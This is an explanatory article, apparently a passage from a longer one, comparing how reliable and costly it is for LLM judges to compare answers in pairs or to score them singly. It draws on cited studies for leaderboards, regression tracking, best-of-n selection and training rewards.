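The order of the answers can matter most when neither is clearly better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* examines such cases. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini judged 29 pairs of good answers, with one answer in each pair written by GPT-4o mini and the other by GPT-4o. Each judge compared each pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times. The judges usually picked a winner, even though their average scores for the two answers barely differed.

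The study measures instability with the flip rate, the share of runs that don't produce the most common verdict:

flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common verdict) / (number of runs)

If a judge chooses A in 40 of 50 runs, B in 8 and a tie in 2, the flip rate is 20%. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across all 29 questions, but it averaged 2.9% on 14 of them and 23.6% on the other 15. The order of the answers varied at random between runs, so position bias may account for some of the flips.

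A majority vote needed an average of 11 comparisons to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. Neither step removes the effect of prompt wording. On ten of the questions, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

A judge that picks a winner between two answers with equal scores may have detected a real difference, as GPT-5 usually had in Landesberg's test. *The Coin Flip Judge?* has no human labels for its pairs, so it can't show whether the winners were better. Repeating a comparison can't show this either, because a judge with a consistent bias gives the same wrong verdict each time.

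Its evidence of position bias is also weak. GPT-4o mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions, but it had written all of those answers itself. The study acknowledges that the model may have preferred its own writing.

Feng and colleagues found that comparisons and scores often conflict when answers are similar. The two formats gave the same preference on 46% to 78% of pairs, depending on the judge, when the answers came from six different models. Agreement fell to 20% to 42% when a single model wrote all the answers.

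### Preference cycles

A judge's preferences form a cycle when it prefers draft A to draft B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these verdicts. If a developer picks a winner by knockout, the result depends on which drafts the judge compares first.

Cycles can arise when the judge changes its standard from pair to pair. It might choose A over B for politeness, B over C for detail, and C over A for brevity. Feng and colleagues call this situational preference. To test this, they had judges write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. Conflicts between the two orders fell by 16.1%, so changing standards probably explain part of the inconsistency, but most of it remained.

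*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation, in which a judge switches between several consistent rankings. Suppose it ranks the drafts A, B, C in a third of runs, B, C, A in another third, and C, A, B in the rest. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of runs. The majority verdicts form a cycle even though the ranking in each run is consistent.

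Three comparisons without ties have eight possible outcomes, two of which are cycles, so random verdicts would produce a cycle 25% of the time. Judges produce fewer cycles than that. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, the cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Tripathi and colleagues found transitivity violations in 10.8% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 7.6% for Llama 3 70B.

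Kim and colleagues report even better figures for Prometheus 2. The 7B model's verdicts were transitive, meaning free of such contradictions, in 97.6% of cases, and the 8x7B model's in 96.8%. The rates were 96.2% for Claude 3 Opus, 95.7% for GPT-4 and 87.1% for Mistral 7B without evaluator training.

But this was an in-domain test. GPT-4 wrote the answers to earn different scores, so they should be easy to rank. Transitivity also doesn't show that the verdicts are right, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also be transitive.

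The conflict between this 97.6% and Prometheus 2's poor result on similar answers is smaller than it looks. Feng and colleagues also counted how many of a judge's 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. For Prometheus 2, the average was 9.5. It gave conflicting verdicts on 59.2% of the 15 pairs, or 8.9 pairs per question, and each conflict requires at least one change. Order effects therefore account for nearly all of the 9.5, which leaves little to blame on cycles. (Some cycles may be hidden, because a pair with conflicting verdicts can go either way in the final ranking.)

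### Does inconsistency spoil a ranking?

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistent verdicts. Most of these verdicts involve texts of similar quality, which matter least for getting a ranking roughly right. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text *i* a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

If two texts' strengths differ by 0.1, the better text should win 52% of comparisons, rising to 95% if they differ by 3. Reversed verdicts on close pairs are therefore unsurprising and tend to cancel out over many comparisons. A reversed verdict on a distant pair is probably a real error, and such errors distort the ranking. In a simulation, judges that agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs produced worse rankings when their errors fell on distant pairs.

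Brocai and Becker then had six models compare 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, showing them every pair in both orders. The table gives results for four of the models on the school texts. Consistency is the share of pairs on which the model gave the same verdict in both orders, and the last column is the Spearman correlation between the model's ranking and the teachers'.

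| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict on 78% of pairs but ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which changed only 22%. Across both sets of texts, consistency on distant pairs correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.897. For consistency on all pairs, the correlation was 0.559, which was not statistically significant, but with only 12 results the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

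The study found no strict cycles. Most of the transitivity violations involved ties, which the researchers recorded whenever swapping the order of the answers changed the winner. A judge might tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C. This is reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

This defence of inconsistent judges works best when the texts vary widely in quality, as school texts and essays do. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs matter more on a leaderboard of similar models. They also matter in best-of-n selection, where all the answers usually come from one model. On such answers, even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting verdicts on a quarter of the pairs.

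## Which format suits which purpose?

Single-answer scoring is suited to deciding whether an answer is good enough, and pairwise comparison to deciding which of two answers is better. Strong judges rank whole systems about equally well with either format, so the cheaper one is usually the better choice for that purpose. Scoring is the natural choice for rubric-based training, which needs a number for every answer.

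### Checking answers against a fixed standard

Suppose a company lets a chatbot send an email automatically only if the email deserves at least a 4 for politeness. The error that matters is misjudging whether an email meets that threshold. Comparing two drafts can't prevent this error, because one draft can be better than the other when both deserve a 2 or when both pass.

The same limit appears in the Bradley–Terry model, where the chance that one draft beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. Adding 10 to every strength leaves those chances unchanged, so however many comparisons a judge makes among the drafts, we can't tell from the results where the pass mark lies.

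That information has to come from somewhere else. One source is a draft that people consider barely acceptable, which the judge can compare with each new one. Another is an assumption about how many answers deserve each score. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how to convert a ranking into scores this way. If 10% of answers are assumed to deserve a 1, the bottom tenth of the ranking gets a 1. This is grading on a curve, so those answers would get a 1 even if all the answers were excellent.

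Scoring is therefore the better format here, and Mao and colleagues name rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the tasks that need it. But the scores themselves have to be accurate, because a lenient judge lets bad emails through even if it ranks them correctly. Before choosing a pass mark, a user should check the judge against human pass-or-fail labels and count wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers separately, because one kind of mistake may do far more harm than the other.

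Showing a judge a second answer can help even when the goal is to score a single one. In *MENLO*, judges' grades matched human grades better when they graded two answers side by side than when they graded one at a time, by up to 12.4% in macro F1. But an answer's grade may then depend on the answer it is paired with. Using the same known answer in every pair should reduce that problem, though *MENLO* didn't test this.

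### Tracking one system over time

A team that tests every new version of its chatbot needs to detect small changes. A consistently lenient judge does no harm here, since it raises every version's average equally. But changing the judge distorts comparisons between versions, so the team should keep the same model version, prompt and rubric, and regrade old answers if it has to switch.

The other danger is mistaking noise for progress. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 350,000 judgments to estimate how large a difference between two systems must be to stand out from noise. With one judge and 30 MT-Bench prompts, the threshold was 0.63 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Using all 80 prompts lowered it only to 0.54. All 17 MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected from published papers were smaller than that.

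More prompts help so little because they remove only some of the noise. In simplified form, the smallest detectable difference is

1.96 × √(2 × (*A*/*n*_prompts + *B*/*n*_judges + *C*/(*n*_prompts × *n*_judges)))

*A* arises because systems do better on some prompts than on others. *B* reflects judges' tastes, since one judge may consistently favour a system that others don't. *C* covers the remaining variation, including changes from run to run. Adding prompts shrinks *A* and *C* but not *B*. *B* may be smaller for successive versions of one chatbot, which probably share a style, than for the varied models in Anand's study.

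The alternative is to compare every version with a fixed baseline, such as the answers from last year's release, and track the win rate. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems against GPT-4o mini on 24 prompts, and the judges' individual preferences mattered much less than in scoring. With unlimited prompts, a single judge's reliability would reach 0.986 (1 is perfect), compared with limits of 0.600 to 0.792 for scoring across the four sets of prompts.

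That contrast overstates the advantage of comparing. The scoring figures come from nine judges, including an outdated one and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current judges, the limits for scoring rose to between 0.798 and 0.929. The comparison test was also small, and when Anand left out the oldest systems, the uncertainty range for one of its results extended down to 0.824. Comparing with a baseline still looks like the better way to detect a change, but the evidence is modest.

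Better prompts can also make scoring more reliable. On the same questions, switching from a general rubric to MT-Bench's own prompt, which uses a ten-point scale and includes reference answers for some categories, raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798.

Anand estimates that with 500 prompts and one judge, only a change of about 10 points in win rate could be distinguished from noise, while the median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points. A system's win rate was also 8.6 points higher when its answers came first. This effect varied between systems, so always using the same order doesn't remove it, and the team should run both orders.

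A baseline also becomes less useful as the chatbot improves. In the Bradley–Terry model, a one-unit gain in strength raises the chatbot's win rate from 50% to 73% if it starts level with the baseline, but only from 95% to 98% if it starts three units ahead. The team then needs a stronger baseline, and should run both for a while to connect the old results with the new.

### Ranking many systems

The number of judge calls matters most when there are many systems. With *n* systems and *m* prompts, scoring every answer takes *mn* calls, while comparing every pair takes *mn*(*n* − 1)/2, or twice that if each pair is judged in both orders. The table gives the totals for 20 systems and 500 prompts, with a baseline that isn't one of the 20.

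| Method | Calls per prompt | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| Score every answer | 20 | 10,000 |
| Compare with a fixed baseline, one order | 20 | 10,000 |
| Compare with a fixed baseline, both orders | 40 | 20,000 |
| Compare every pair, one order | 190 | 95,000 |
| Compare every pair, both orders | 380 | 190,000 |

At one cent per call, scoring would cost $100 and the full set of comparisons $1,900. The real cost difference is larger because the judge reads two answers in each comparison.

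A judge can get many individual pairs wrong and still rank two systems correctly overall, which is what matters when comparing them. Suppose system A's emails get a 4 on 60% of prompts and a 3 on the rest, while system B's get a 4 on half and a 3 on half. The two systems tie on about half the prompts. Over 500 prompts, A averages 3.6 and B 3.5, a difference about three times its standard error.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested how much this averaging helps. They had twelve judges rank 18 chatbots and compared the rankings with one based on people's votes in Chatbot Arena. Each score was an average of the possible scores from 0 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, which reduces ties. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human ranking for seven of the judges on the 500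 Arena Hard prompts, with an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline.

| Judge | Average score | Every pair, both orders | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.963 | 0.944 | 0.953 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.946 | 0.938 | 0.928 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.917 | 0.810 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.721 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.686 | 0.934 | 0.899 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.674 | 0.744 | 0.737 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 | 0.666 | 0.627 |

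The two strongest judges ranked the systems as well by scoring answers as by comparing every pair, and scoring took a seventeenth as many calls. In tests on single pairs of answers, however, GPT-4 was far more accurate when it compared the two answers than when it scored them.

Gao and colleagues conclude that weaker judges should compare answers rather than score them, which fits the last three rows. Two exceptions, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B, ranked the systems better by scoring, and did so by wider margins on a second set of prompts, from AlpacaEval. A user with a mid-sized judge therefore has to test both formats.

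How the scores are combined also matters. On AlpacaEval, the average scores from Llama 3.1 70B as a judge had a correlation of only 0.560 with the human ranking. Counting which system scored higher on each prompt instead raised the correlation to 0.884, with no extra calls. Most of the judge's scores were nearly the same, and the prompt-by-prompt count preserved the small differences. This method isn't reliable, though, because on Arena Hard it lowered Mixtral's correlation from 0.674 to 0.269.

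If the budget allows only 10,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' results suggest it is better to spread them over many prompts. Comparing 20 of the 190 pairs on each of 500 prompts should work better than comparing all 190 on about 53 prompts.

Comparing every system with one fixed baseline takes fewer comparisons than pairing all the systems with each other, but the choice of baseline affects the ranking. For most of the strong judges, stronger baselines gave worse rankings, perhaps because a baseline that beats nearly every other system leaves little difference between their win rates.

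Every method was less reliable at ranking systems of similar quality. When GPT-4o judged AlpacaEval answers from systems within about 40 Arena rating points of each other, its Kendall correlation with the human order fell by about 0.25. A sensible plan for a long leaderboard is to score every system first, then use the remaining budget to compare close rivals directly. The judge should be tested on ranking systems, because Gao and colleagues found that accuracy on single pairs poorly predicted how well a judge does this.

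### Sorting with fewer comparisons

PairS, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, avoids comparing every pair by sorting the answers. Its simplest version is merge sort, a standard sorting procedure in which the judge decides each comparison. With four drafts of an email, it could work like this:

1. The judge compares A with B and C with D. A and C win, which gives two short ranked lists.
2. It compares the two leaders, A and C. C wins and takes first place.
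3. It compares A with D, the next draft in C's list. A wins and takes second place.
4. It compares B with D to settle third and fourth place.

That makes five comparisons instead of six. The reduction grows quickly with the number of answers, and 20 answers need at most 69 comparisons instead of 190. Over 500 prompts, the total falls from 95,000 to at most 34,500, still more than three times the number of evaluator calls needed for scoring. PairS ranks the answers to one prompt, so ranking systems requires averaging each system's rank across prompts.

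Liu and colleagues tested PairS on sets of 16 summaries of the same article. The simple version typically ranked the summaries as well as Elo, the chess rating system, with about 30% of the comparisons. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, its rankings had a correlation of 0.53 with human ratings of coherence, compared with 0.44 for scoring. The judges tested are from 2023 and early 2024, so the size of the gain may differ with current ones.

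Comparing summaries in pairs did not help much with factual consistency. Mistral 7B's correlation with human ratings was 0.37 when it scored summaries and 0.28 when it compared them using simple PairS. People had given 86.7% of the summaries the top score for consistency, so most pairs had no real difference in consistency.

The method needs fewer calls because it assumes that preferences are transitive. If C beats A and A beats B, the judge never compares C with B, so one wrong verdict can misplace an answer and no later comparison corrects it. Another version keeps several possible rankings when the judge's verdict is uncertain, but needs more calls.

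For very large collections, PairS ranks a sample of about 100 texts, then places each remaining text by comparing it with the middle text in the ranking, then with the middle text of the half where it belongs, and so on. Placing each one takes at most seven comparisons. For one of the team's datasets, which has 1,056 stories, ranking the sample and placing the rest would take about 7,300 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 557,040.

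### Choosing the best of several answers

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of answers to the same prompt, especially at the top. Leniency and scoring differences between prompts don't affect the choice, but ties make it harder to pick the best answer.

For two answers, most of the evidence favours comparing them in both orders rather than scoring each one separately. Scoring is safer if the answers may contain padding or other surface polish that sways comparisons, as in the adversarial pairs that Jeong and colleagues used. For more than two answers the choice is less clear, because scoring did better in Landesberg's small test with four.

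To reduce the number of calls, users can score all the answers and compare only those tied for the top score. With eight answers, three of them tied for first, this takes eight scores and six comparisons (three pairs, each in both orders), or 14 calls instead of the 56 needed to compare every pair. This method fails if the best answer gets a low score, so users should check how often that happens.

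A pairwise judge's verdict sometimes changes from run to run because the two answers are equally good, as may have happened in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. A developer who just needs an answer to send loses little by accepting either one, but a researcher shouldn't treat a win from one such run as evidence that one model is better.

### Combining the two formats

Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, used M-Prometheus 14B in a procedure that combines both formats:

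1. The judge compares answers A and B, then compares them again in the opposite order.
2. If both verdicts name the same answer, that answer wins.
3. If the verdicts conflict, the judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 5.
4. The higher score wins, and equal scores count as a tie.

This keeps the order of the answers from deciding the winner and lets the judge record a tie, which Prometheus models can't do when comparing. The fallback adds relatively few calls when there are many systems. Comparing 20 systems in both orders takes 380 calls per prompt, and scoring every answer once adds at most 20. The scoring prompt in the paper mentions a reference answer but doesn't include one, so adding one might improve the fallback.

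The team ranked 20 models on MT-Bench questions and paraphrases of them. M-Prometheus's rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.83 with the Arena leaderboard, compared with 0.86 for GPT-5, which judged each pair with a single prompt. Leaving out the prompts that produced the most preference cycles raised these correlations to 0.86 and 0.89. An open 14B judge came close to a much stronger closed one, but the paper doesn't test M-Prometheus without the fallback, so it's unclear how much the fallback contributed.

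Scoring every answer first and directly comparing only those that tie may work as well as comparing every pair. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tests whether judges can tell when a chatbot appropriately uses what it knows about a user. Five judges evaluated the same 403 pairs in both formats, with one appropriate and one flawed answer in each pair. When scoring, they rated the appropriate answer higher in 63.0% of pairs and gave both answers the same score in 35.9%, leaving 1.1% in which they rated the flawed answer higher. When comparing the answers directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time.

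These figures imply that scoring the answers first and comparing them only when the scores tied would have been right on 88% to 99% of all pairs. The lower limit comes from assuming that comparison was right on every pair the scores had separated, in which case it was still right on 69% of the ties. This method would have taken about 2.7 calls per pair, compared with 2 for comparing every pair in both orders.

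### Supplying a reward for training

In their August 2026 study of small judges, Xie and colleagues used the judges' scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. Their training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the average for several answers to the same question. The judge therefore has to separate good answers from bad ones within that group, because the model being trained has little to learn from if every answer gets nearly full marks.

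Scoring single answers works well for supplying rewards in GRPO training. Scoring eight answers takes eight judgments, while comparing every pair takes 28, and a checklist score also records which items an answer failed. In principle, comparisons could supply the reward too, since GRPO uses only the relative differences between rewards, but Xie and colleagues didn't train a model that way.

One study trained a 4B Qwen3 model on science questions, changing only the judge that supplied the reward. Four judges were classifiers that read a Qwen3 model's internal activity, and the fifth was an 8B model that wrote its verdicts. The table shows how often each kind of judge agreed with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of answers, and the rubric score GPT-4o gave the trained model.

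| Reward judge | Agreement with GPT-4o (macro F1) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6B, classifier | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, classifier | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, classifier | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, classifier | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Using the 1.7B classifier as the reward produced the best model, although the 4B and 8B classifiers agreed more closely with GPT-4o. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger classifiers gave too many answers nearly full marks. A judge's accuracy on fixed answers therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it works as a reward, and developers should compare judges by training models with them when they can.

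The 1.7B classifier also took less judging time, 2.3 hours compared with 25 for the 8B judge with written verdicts. It shortened the full training run by less, from 11.2 hours to 8.9, because many judging calls ran in parallel. Labelling 500 answers to train the classifier cost about $2.43.

The comparison is partly circular, because GPT-4o both labelled the classifiers' training data and graded the final models. The model trained with the 1.7B classifier did improve on the untrained model, though. In a blind check, human annotators preferred its answers on 72 of 100 questions, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a separate set of hard science questions, rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check included the model trained on written verdicts, so the lead of 0.643 over 0.594 is based only on GPT-4o's grades.

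### A test to run on local data

The best format varies so much with the judge and the task that a small local test is worth more than any published average. A few hundred pairs are enough to reveal a large gap:

1. Collect real prompts and two answers to each, from the systems or versions that the judge will have to separate. Answers with planted flaws would make the test too easy.
2. Ask people to choose the better answer or declare a tie, and to mark whether each answer is good enough to use. Have two people label some of the same pairs, to show how much agreement is possible.
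3. Run the judge in both formats, with the same criterion and the same reference material. A reference raised scoring accuracy by almost six points in the test by Shi and colleagues, so giving it to only one format would spoil the comparison.
4. Compare each pair in both orders, and let the judge declare ties if it can.
5. Repeat part of the test to see how often scores and verdicts change. Turn off caching first: in Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially stored copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.
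6. Record the ties, the accuracy under each tie rule, the share of verdicts that change with the order, and the cost in tokens as well as calls.

*PersEvalBench* has enough figures to show what such a report might look like. In the table, a comparison counts as a tie when swapping the order of the two answers changes the winner.

| Result | Scoring | Comparing in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 36% | 10% |
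| Wrong answer preferred | 1% | 6% |
| Accuracy, ties as errors | 63% | 84% |
| Accuracy, ties as half right | 81% | 89% |
| Accuracy, ties left out | 98% | 93% |
| Calls per pair | 2 | 2 |

A developer who must always pick an answer should go by the half-right row and use pairwise comparison. One who can send ties to a person might prefer scoring, which rarely chose the wrong answer but tied on over a third of the pairs. Neither format showed whether a flawed answer used too much personal information or too little, so a user who needs to know that should ask the judge to name the error.

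To judge whether a gap is real, count the pairs on which only one format was right. If comparing alone is right on *b* pairs out of *N* and scoring alone on *c*, the gap is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, with a 95% margin of about

1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*)/*N*

With 300 pairs, *b* = 40 and *c* = 20, pairwise comparison is 6.7 points more accurate than single-answer scoring, with a margin of error of 5.0 points. The advantage is probably real, but it could be as small as two points, in which case the cheaper format may be the better choice.
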